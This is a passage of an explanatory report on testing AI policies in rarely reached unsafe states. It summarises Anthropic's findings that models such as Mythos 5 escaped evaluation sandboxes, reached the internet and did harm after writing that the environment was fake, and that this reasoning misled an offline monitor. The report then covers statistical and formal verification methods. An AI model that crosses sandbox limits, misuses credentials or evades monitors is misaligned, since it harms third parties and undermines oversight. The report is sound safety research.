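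The auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so a fixed test would probably find it less often. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met there as bots or actors. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing that the environment was fake. The environment was in fact fake, so their reasoning may have been sound, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

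A second simulation used ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all these simulations, but in this one the older Sonnet 4.6 attempted to cross in 70% of runs.

Newer models also generally did better when they took over the real transcripts just before a harmful step. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the step in about 75% to 85% of reruns, depending on the incident. Opus 5 always declined in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never declined in the internal model's transcript.

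Two later tests found further improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in another evaluation, Siren, the misuse rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

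### What Anthropic found in the training

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. One possible cause is that models train in simulations. Many training tasks use mock websites and applications, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right, and its reckless actions there harm nobody. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of a fault. In one case, it paid with a colleague's card after reasoning that this was fine in a sandbox.

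Anthropic suggests that this kind of training may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Real systems would then be the states that training never visited, and the models' behaviour there would be a by-product of training in environments where that behaviour did no damage. However, such episodes became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged them directly.

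Anthropic is more confident about a second factor. It had developed training tasks to teach models about boundaries, for example by making success impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it, partly because weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

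The two versions also differed in other rewards, so comparing them is inconclusive. A later experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider range of boundary tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning dropped from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored about 4.1.

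Faulty training tasks may also play a part. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In another simulated attack, a model trained this way broke into a third party's systems in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so. This shows that training on exploitable tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the four incidents.

### What changed, and what METR has published

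Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of internet access, and resumed them after adding new safeguards. A monitor now watches each run as it happens. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.

Other changes also apply to outside partners. They must confirm that every challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for solutions outside it. They must also state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and give the model a reason to misread what it sees.

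Reviewing transcripts afterwards is a weaker safeguard. When Anthropic ran one of its existing offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the harm. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and employees. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

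METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. On 23 November, its list of updates contained no report on the incidents, although the list leaves out some of its work. Two other METR publications could be mistaken for these findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. A November report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that it is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

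### The register entry

The middle column below shows the entry Anthropic could have written in early 2026, reconstructed from what it later disclosed. The last column updates that entry with the August changes and the September tests.

| | Early 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded state | Model in an attack exercise with a route to the internet | The same |
| Barrier | Network configuration of the partner's environment | Hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's own interface |
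| Evidence | A shared understanding that the environment was offline | Check before every evaluation, plus supervised attempts by the model to escape |
| Who maintains it | Unclear between Anthropic and the partner, Irregular | The partner, under practices set by Anthropic |
| What would break it | One machine in the exercise with a live connection | An unknown flaw in the sandbox, or an evaluation that needs internet access |
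| How anyone would notice | No reliable alarm; automated review of some transcripts afterwards | Real-time monitor that ends the run |
| What the policy would do inside | Unknown | Severe harm in 82% of simulated runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1 |

Filling in the evidence row would have exposed the assumption first, because doing it properly means trying to reach the internet from inside the exercise. The check has to cover every machine a model might take over. The internal research model got online through its targets, which had their own connections, so a check from its starting machine alone might have found nothing wrong.

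## Testing the policy inside excluded states

The last row of a register entry covers what the policy would do after its barrier fails. Ordinary test runs rarely show this, because few or none of them enter the excluded state. A tester can learn much more from the same number of runs by starting some of them inside that state and testing the barrier separately.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs a policy n times and sees no harm. If each run causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

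(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. This result is the *rule of three*: if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what was known before the test.

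A test of 10,000 runs with no harmful runs rules out rates above about 1 in 3,300. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs were harmful, about one-seventh of that rate. At the review's rate, a test of 10,000 runs would contain 0.43 harmful runs on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.43), or about 65%. A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A result of zero also does not show how far below the limit the true rate lies. Plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it will almost always return zero for both (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

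### Testing the barrier and the policy separately

Suppose a model does harm 82% of the time once inside the excluded state, the rate for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise. Two runs started there have a 0.18², or about 3%, chance of both ending without harm, and so about a 97% chance of exposing the problem. The table gives the number of runs needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The last column assumes that 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs enters the state.

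| Conditional failure rate | Runs started inside | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 2 | about 36,500 |
| 50% | 5 | about 60,000 |
| 10% | 29 | about 300,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 3 million |

Testing the barrier and the policy separately can also support a limit on the overall rate of harm. Suppose a barrier holds in 3,000 independent trials, and 300 runs started on the far side produce no failures. The rule of three puts the entry rate below 1 in 1,000 and the conditional failure rate below 1 in 100, so the rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence that both hold is at least 90%. Supporting the same claim with ordinary runs would take about 230,000 of them without a failure.

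This shortcut works only if the barrier is tested under the same loads, attacks and configuration errors as in deployment, and if the runs started inside the excluded states resemble runs that enter those states in real use.

Keeping the two numbers separate also shows which tests to repeat after a change. Repairing a firewall changes the entry rate, but earlier results on the policy's behavior inside the excluded states remain useful as long as the policy and the ways the system enters those states stay the same. Retraining the policy can change both numbers.

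### When runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but runs whose outcomes share a cause are not independent. Ten thousand runs behind the same working firewall are in effect one test of that firewall. Runs spread across five separately configured environments test the configuration only five times. Even if each environment had a 45% chance of being misconfigured, all five would pass about 5% of the time.

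The six harmful runs in Anthropic's review were also related. Four of them affected the same organisation, according to the passage of Anthropic's report that Willison (2026) quotes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that a single outside partner built the evaluations behind all four incidents found so far. If a test contains either all of an incident's harmful runs or none of them, counting three incidents is more accurate than counting six runs. The chance that 10,000 runs include no harmful run then rises from 65% to about 81%. The review also mixed several models, so its average rate may not apply to any one model.

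The same problem affects runs started inside an excluded state. The 97% figure holds only if each run independently has an 82% chance of failure. If 82% of starting situations always led to harm and the other 18% never did, two runs from the same situation would reveal the harm only 82% of the time, so spreading the runs over different situations is better than repeating one.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed the transcript of the fourth incident. If testers catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If a developer fixes the policy after a failure, the count has to restart at zero, preferably with new starting situations, since the fix may work only for the old ones.

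### How to start a run in an excluded state

In a simulator, the tester saves an ordinary state, changes the variable that represents the barrier, and lets the policy continue. For the warehouse robot, the tester could set the fence to "down" while the robot is two metres from the ledge, then repeat the trial with different speeds, loads and directions. Each trial should have a matching run with the fence up, because if the robot also fails in that run, the missing fence isn't the cause.

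The tester should first break one barrier at a time to find out which one the policy depends on. Later tests should combine faults that a single event could cause, such as the loss of both the fence and its tilt switches, because a policy that copes with either fault alone may fail when both occur.

For a language-model agent, the tester can do the equivalent by opening one route out of a sealed environment. The route should lead only to machines the tester owns, because the agent may attack whatever it finds there.

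The tester can also resume a recorded run partway through. The tester restores everything that affected the agent at the chosen step, including its files, network settings and conversation, then breaks the barrier and lets the agent continue. Anthropic resampled its incidents this way. Resuming from several different steps shows how much of the failure rate comes from the agent's record of its own earlier steps.

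Leaving the history out can be just as misleading. Copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the output from its incident as real when shown each piece alone, but the model almost never did so during the run. A test that presented only the latest output would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to notice that it had left the exercise.

### Searching for bad states

These procedures test only situations that somebody thought of. *Fuzzing* searches for others by automatically making many small changes to a program's input and checking for failures. To test a policy this way, a fuzzer changes recorded states, runs the policy from each new state, and bases the next round on the changes that seem to bring the policy closer to harm.

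The share of fuzzing runs that fail is not a conditional failure rate, because the fuzzer deliberately selects bad states. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, raise the same objection to automated *red teaming*, the search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. They note that it shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is. The rule of three also does not apply when a search finds no failures, since the search may have looked in the wrong place.

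Fuzzing can also produce impossible combinations of variables. It might place the robot at the open edge at full speed with its wheels locked and its camera showing an intact fence. A failure in such a state may never occur in use, but testers shouldn't discard every contradictory state, because a broken sensor can cause real contradictions. They can check whether a sequence of allowed steps leads from a normal start to the state, assuming the barrier fails. A simpler option is to vary the events and let the simulator compute the resulting state. If the fuzzer varies when a forklift hits the fence, the robot's speed, position and camera image will at least be consistent with one another.

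Language models may also recognise that a test is artificial, as the newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated exercise. The measured failure rate will be too high if a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, and too low if it behaves well because it suspects a test. Testers can vary the realism of the environment and report separate failure rates for runs in which the model mentions a simulation and runs in which it does not. The average over all runs is a poor guide to deployment if these rates differ widely. Similar rates make the result more credible, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

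### A faulty policy or a hopeless state

When a run started in an excluded state ends in harm, it may be that no policy could have prevented the harm from that state. The developer then has to strengthen the barrier that keeps the system out of the state, or change what the policy does before the system gets there. If a different policy could have prevented the harm, retraining can help.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) makes this distinction exact. The developer lists the *fail states*, such as "robot has fallen", and all the possible outcomes of each action. A state is safe if some policy can guarantee that the system never enters a fail state from there, and unsafe if no policy can. A *fault* is an action in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one.

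Suppose the fence is down and the robot has these options:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| In the aisle | Drive slowly | Aisle, or edge at low speed |
| In the aisle | Drive fast | Aisle, or edge at high speed |
| Edge at low speed | Reverse | Aisle |
| Edge at low speed | Drive forward | Fallen |
| Edge at high speed | Brake | Edge at low speed, or fallen |
| Edge at high speed | Turn | Aisle, or fallen |

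To find the unsafe states, Schmalz and Jain give each fail state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeat this update until nothing changes:

V(s) ← minimum over actions a of [maximum over possible next states s′ of V(s′)]

If the robot reaches the edge at high speed, both actions may end in a fall, so the value becomes 1. At low speed it can reverse, so the value stays 0. The value is also 0 in the aisle, because the robot can drive slowly there. If a policy drives fast down the aisle and then falls, its mistake was driving fast, so a test that started at the edge at high speed would record a failure but not its cause.

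For large problems, a tester needs a faster method than updating every state. In a 2025 testing procedure, Jain and other researchers traced a policy's paths to failure and checked the states along them with an algorithm called TarjanSafe. It tries actions one after another and backtracks when they lead to unsafe states. Schmalz and Jain prove that it can waste enormous amounts of time re-exploring the same states. In one family of tasks, a task with 30 layers has only 62 states but about a billion paths, and TarjanSafe has to follow all of them.

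Working backwards from the fail states takes, in the worst case, time proportional to the number of possible transitions. But the benchmarks had so many fail states that this method ran out of memory. Schmalz and Jain therefore propose iPI, an algorithm that starts with a candidate policy and checks the states it can reach. When every action in one of those states may lead to a known unsafe state, iPI marks that state as unsafe too and changes the policy as little as possible to avoid it. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unsafe state, or when the starting state itself turns out to be unsafe.

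iPI runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, even in the worst case. It decided almost all the test states within a second, in problems with up to 80 integer variables. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the older benchmarks and scaled exponentially better on safe states in a version of Flappy Bird.

The definition does not account for probabilities. If braking at high speed prevents 99% of falls and turning prevents 10%, the state is unsafe because neither action prevents every fall, and choosing to turn does not count as a fault. A tester should therefore also estimate the lowest failure rate that any controller could achieve from that state. The method needs a finite model that lists every possible outcome. If the list omits one, the algorithm may classify an unsafe state as safe.

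Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent on a real network. But an agent that finds itself in an excluded state can usually avoid further harm by ending its run, so most such states are probably not hopeless. The tester should confirm that ending the run works, since a software error blocked all eight of Opus 4.6's attempts to quit.

### Combining model checking with a search

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, a developer can build a simplified finite model from recordings. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) check such a model and then search for failures it leaves out.

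One method groups recorded states into a small graph, with arrows showing the policy's moves between groups and their estimated probabilities. A neural network, the *risk critic*, estimates the future safety cost in each group, and groups whose estimate exceeds a threshold count as unsafe. A program called Storm then checks a requirement such as "with probability at least 95%, the policy reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state". If the requirement fails, Storm returns a path that violates it.

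Even if the requirement holds, the policy may be unsafe, because the recordings may lack the relevant states. The method then runs the policy from the riskiest recorded states. It uses the agreement among five networks to estimate how familiar each state is. When a state is too familiar, the method shifts it towards states where the policy's value estimates are inconsistent. It reports a violation when the risk critic's output exceeds a threshold.

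Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks and an insulin-dosing simulator, limiting the search to 100 episodes. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. The search found 94 in the maze and 86 in the other navigation task, more than either of two rival methods. On insulin dosing, the rival method DRLFuzz found the most violations, 100.

In the dosing task, the violations that DRLFuzz found were less varied than the new method's and closer to the recorded data, at an average distance of 5.8 compared with more than 49. In both navigation tasks, however, DRLFuzz found the more varied violations, and it was generally the fastest method.

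These counts need caution because a violation here means the risk critic predicted a crash, which may never happen. The main text also doesn't describe any check that the altered states can occur, so a large distance from the data could equally mean that the search found a new kind of failure or an impossible state.

The clearest reason to keep testing after the model check comes from an experiment in which Le and colleagues added a shield that switched to a safer policy when the estimated risk was high. With the shield, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in one and 57 in the other. The results also depended on the quality of the graph. When Le and colleagues grouped states with a simpler method, Storm found two violations in one task and none in the others.

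Le and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of missing a violation. The proof assumes that the graph includes every unsafe path or marks its starting point as risky, that the risk critic is nearly correct everywhere, and that the five networks reliably detect unfamiliar states. Developers have least reason to trust these assumptions in states missing from the data.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

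Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a model may answer billions of requests after being tested on a few thousand. *Importance sampling* can estimate a very small probability by making the rare event more common in the test and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure has weight p(x)/q(x).

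Starting runs inside an excluded state is a simple case of importance sampling. Suppose the robot's fence is down in 1 of 10,000 normal runs, but the tester takes it down in 500 of 1,000 test runs. Each of those 500 runs gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of them end in a fall and none of the other runs do, the estimated rate of harm is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That equals the entry rate of 1 in 10,000 times the 10% failure rate when the fence is down.

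Wu and Hilton tested more elaborate versions on three small language models. They estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be a model's top choice on random inputs. They used about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling gave the best results. Fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extending it to the rare cases did worse, but still better than plain sampling. This second method can work without finding a single failure, which could matter when triggers are nearly impossible to find. For example, if a model failed only on inputs with one particular cryptographic code, a search would find nothing, although the probability of failure would be easy to calculate.

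Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful. When underestimates were much worse, a method from Wu and Hilton that tended to overestimate could do better.

Other work considers whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, samples from that version, and reweights the results. It reports estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from a less safe version of the model, and aims to estimate the probability of failures as rare as one in a billion.

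Eshra and colleagues estimate how often a model's responses cross a danger threshold, using a method that needs no access to the model's internals. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the top 10%, and 30% of the final group crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.0003. With as few as 200 responses, they estimated how often models produce extremely long output. The estimates depend heavily on how the method generates prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in deployment.

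In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even when no sampled answer shows it. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. The points for the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it.

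In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Even if each of a million queries has only a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

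These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. That assumption fails when a barrier is present throughout testing but absent in deployment. If every test query reaches a model in a sealed environment, the fitted line predicts behavior only in sealed environments, however far the tester extends it. Importance sampling has the same limit, since an input with zero probability under normal conditions gets a weight of zero.

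Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. For a sealed evaluation, that would mean including some runs with an open connection, then testing the barrier separately to estimate how often such runs would occur in practice. They add that this requires a very strict definition of catastrophe, because otherwise a model could meet the definition by accident somewhere in such a wide range of inputs.

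## Proving that a state cannot be reached

If n test runs never enter an excluded state, the entry rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A proof can show that the rate is exactly zero, even in episodes too rare to sample, but it holds only for a stated description of the starting states, the dynamics and the policy.

### What the proof consists of

Nobody can check infinitely many episodes one at a time, so a proof works with a set of states. The set must meet three conditions:

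- It contains every starting state.
- It is closed, meaning that every allowed step from a state in the set leads to a state in the set.
- It leaves out the excluded state.

A set that meets the first two conditions is an *inductive invariant*. Every episode starts inside the set, and a system that is inside at one step is still inside at the next, so it never leaves. If the third condition also holds, the system never enters the excluded state.

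If a set is not closed, the excluded state may still be unreachable, because the step out of the set may begin in a state that the system never enters. The developer then has to try a different set.

### A robot that steers along a line

Suppose the warehouse robot follows a painted line, and x is its sideways distance from the line in metres. It starts at x = 0, and the open edge is at x = 2.5. At each step its new position is

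x′ = 0.5x + u

where u is the policy's steering command. The control program clips u, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

The set of positions with |x| ≤ 2 is closed, because the largest possible next value of |x| is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The set contains the start but not the edge, so the robot cannot reach the edge.

Now suppose that bumps in the floor can also push the robot by up to 0.1 in either direction. From x = 2 it can reach 2.1, so the set is no longer closed. Widening the set to 2.1 is not enough, since the next step can reach 2.15. The smallest closed symmetric interval has a half-width c that reproduces itself:

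c = 0.5c + 1 + 0.1, so c = 2.2

The edge is still outside. For bumps of up to d, the same calculation gives c = 2(1 + d), which reaches 2.5 when d = 0.25. If bumps on the real floor can reach 0.3, the proof no longer applies, and a policy that always steers towards the edge can cross it on the fifth step. The register entry for this edge should therefore give 0.25 as the limit on bumps and name someone who measures them.

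This proof uses only the clipping, so it applies to every policy and still holds after retraining. However, it assumes the worst steering that the clip allows. If the edge were at 1.5, the proof would fail even for a policy that always steers back to the line. Proving that such a policy is safe requires bounds on its network's outputs.

### Bounding a network's output over a region

Suppose the edge is at 1.5, the floor is smooth, and the robot starts anywhere within 1 metre of the line. The policy is u = −x, so each step halves the robot's distance from the line. A small neural network computes this policy as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). ReLU, a standard building block of such networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

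The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values of each part. For x between −1 and 1, both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1. Adding 0.5x gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5, which touches the edge. The bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the position x = 1 with the command the network gives at x = −1.

Modern tools instead keep each neuron between two straight lines that depend on the input. For x between −1 and 1:

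0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

Subtracting gives −x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5, so the next position lies between −0.5x − 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. When |x| ≤ 1, both bounds lie between −1 and 1, so the set |x| ≤ 1 is closed and the proof succeeds.

When linear bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller regions and bounds each one, a method called *branch and bound*. In this example, splitting at x = 0 makes the bounds exact, because each ReLU is then either always on or always off. A larger network may need splits for many neurons, and each split can double the number of regions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case time of known exact methods grows exponentially with network size. On the benchmark policies they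 compare, tools based on linear bounds handled large numbers of checks better than exact solvers.

These tools can also check a policy's next action inside an excluded state. A developer could describe a region of inputs, such as "fence down, edge less than half a metre ahead, any load", and check whether the network ever gives "forward" the highest score. A proof that it never does requires no model of the dynamics, but it covers only one decision at a time.

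Other tools find every input in a region for which the policy chooses an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took about 1 hour 46 minutes to do this for an aircraft collision-avoidance task, while an approximate method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

### Following sets of states forward

A tool can check more than one decision by starting with a box that contains every starting state, computing a box that contains every possible next state, and repeating this for T steps. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact sets is generally intractable, so each box may be larger than necessary but must contain every state reachable at that step. If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for T steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning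 and Verification* (2026) describes how the calculation can also run backwards from the unsafe states.

If a later box fits inside an earlier one, the boxes up to that point form an inductive invariant and the proof covers all future steps. But the looseness of each box carries over to the next. With the simplest bounds and the clip, the computed half-width for the steering robot grows from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, while the robot's greatest possible distance from the line shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, says that this accumulated error limits such tools to a fixed number of steps.

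*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two common ways to analyze the network and dynamics together. One pushes sets of states forward step by step, which loses too much precision. The other writes the whole problem as equations with yes-or-no choices, which is more precise but doesn't scale to large networks. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, links the copies of the network and the dynamics for all T steps in one graph. It passes linear bounds through the graph, so it tracks how a position at one step relates to a command at another. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron or a region of the dynamics.

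Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scale the central obstacle. They say the best existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous systems need.

Real robots move between decisions, so a proof that checks positions only at each decision could miss a collision in between. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) accounts for this motion by alternating between bounding the network's command and calculating every position the robot could pass through while that command is in force.

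One way to get a guarantee without a time limit is to first prove that a *control envelope*, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state, is safe. The clip on the steering command is a simple example. A one-step tool then checks that the network always stays within the envelope. *Vancomycert* describes one such method, VerSAILLE, in which any network that passes the check has the same guarantee as the envelope. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

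### Turning the policy into a finite graph

For tasks with discrete actions, *policy predicate abstraction* groups states by which of a few true-or-false conditions (*predicates*) they satisfy. An arrow leads from one group to another if, in at least one state of the first group, the policy picks an action that can lead to the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe, and the groups reachable from the start together form an inductive invariant.

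Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 9, with the open edge at cell 9, and the robot starts in cell 0, 1 or 2. In each of cells 0 to 5, the policy moves the robot forward one cell, and in cell 6 it moves the robot back one. In cells 7 and 8, which the robot never visited in training, the policy happens to move it forward.

1. The first predicate is "cell 9 or above", which gives the groups 0–8 and 9. An arrow joins them, because the policy moves forward from cell 8. But one forward move from a real starting cell cannot reach the edge, so this path is *spurious*. The program works out that the robot would have to be in cell 8 first, and adds the predicate "cell 8 or above".
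2. The groups are now 0–7, 8 and 9. A path still leads to the edge, this time through cell 7. It is spurious too, so the program adds "cell 7 or above".
3. The groups are now 0–6, 7, 8 and 9. The robot could enter cell 7 only by moving forward from cell 6, where the policy moves back. No arrow leaves the group 0–6, so the edge is unreachable.

The proof is correct even though this policy drives off the edge from cells 7 and 8. If a forklift pushes the robot into cell 7, which the model does not account for, the robot falls two steps later. Proving that the entry rate is zero therefore does not lower the conditional failure rate.

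*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method with hand-written predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice of predicates. It also handled paths that the robot could physically follow but the policy would not, because the policy picks a different action in some state along the way. The program looks for another state in the same group where the policy picks the required action, and adds predicates that separate the two states.

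The tested networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In the block tasks, the policy moves blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles and must avoid certain arrangements. The results table gives the time to reach a verdict for policies trained to ignore the cost of moves, with a limit of 12 hours.

| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
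|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 seconds | Safe, 13 seconds | Safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 minutes | Safe, 5 minutes | Safe, 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 hours | No verdict | No verdict |
| 8-puzzle | Unsafe, 5 minutes | Safe, 11.1 hours | Safe, 11.7 hours |

Across 27 combinations of task and network, the program proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and reached no verdict on 7. General-purpose verification software found some of the unsafe policies faster but proved none safe.

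Each neuron adds an either-or choice to every question about an arrow, and each new predicate can double the number of groups. In practice, the program could rarely handle more than about 80 predicates.

### Proving a limit on the probability

Often the excluded state is reachable but unlikely, and the developer wants a proven bound on the probability of reaching it. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to calculate one. The program finds lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state over unlimited time. The calculation uses the worst starting state and, where the model lists several outcomes without probabilities, the worst of those outcomes. Ordinary sampling cannot cover every combination of starting state and outcome.

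The program finished on 16 of 32 test cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For one four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, it took 2.1 hours to show that the probability was between 17% and 19%. In ten of the finished cases, the probability was at least 95%. Of the 16 unfinished cases, ten ended with limits of 10% and 100%, which narrow the probability very little.

The lowest upper limit for any policy was 19%. The researchers had built chance failures into these tasks, and by default the program stopped once the two limits were within 5 percentage points of each other. The results therefore don't show that the program could confirm an entry rate of 1 in 10,000.

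A neural network can also learn to estimate the probability of a future violation. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) defines this probability as 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise as the average of its value over the possible next states. The estimate can guide training, but it isn't a proof. Like other bootstrapped values, it can be badly wrong in states that training never visited.

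### Safe zones that a policy rarely leaves

A different approach looks for a small set of states that contains most of a policy's episodes. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, define the *escape probability* of a set F for episodes of H steps:

Δ(F) = the probability that an episode visits at least one state outside F

The set of all states has an escape probability of 0 but excludes nothing, so the aim is to find the smallest set whose escape probability is at most a chosen limit ρ. The developer can then inspect or test every state in the set and treat everything outside it as an excluded state with an entry rate of at most ρ. This set is a "safe zone" only in the sense that the policy rarely leaves it, so if a policy always ends by driving off a ledge, its safe zone includes the states in which it falls.

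Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, even for two-step episodes with known dynamics. Choosing the most visited states doesn't work well either, because an episode escapes the set if any of its states is missing. In a test on a 900-cell grid, 60 cells chosen greedily by how often the policy visited them contained no complete route, so every test episode escaped.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm needs only sampled episodes:

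1. Start with a set F that contains only the starting state.
2. Sample an episode. If it visits m states outside F, add them all with probability 1/m.
3. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from fresh episodes. Stop when the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is the allowed error.

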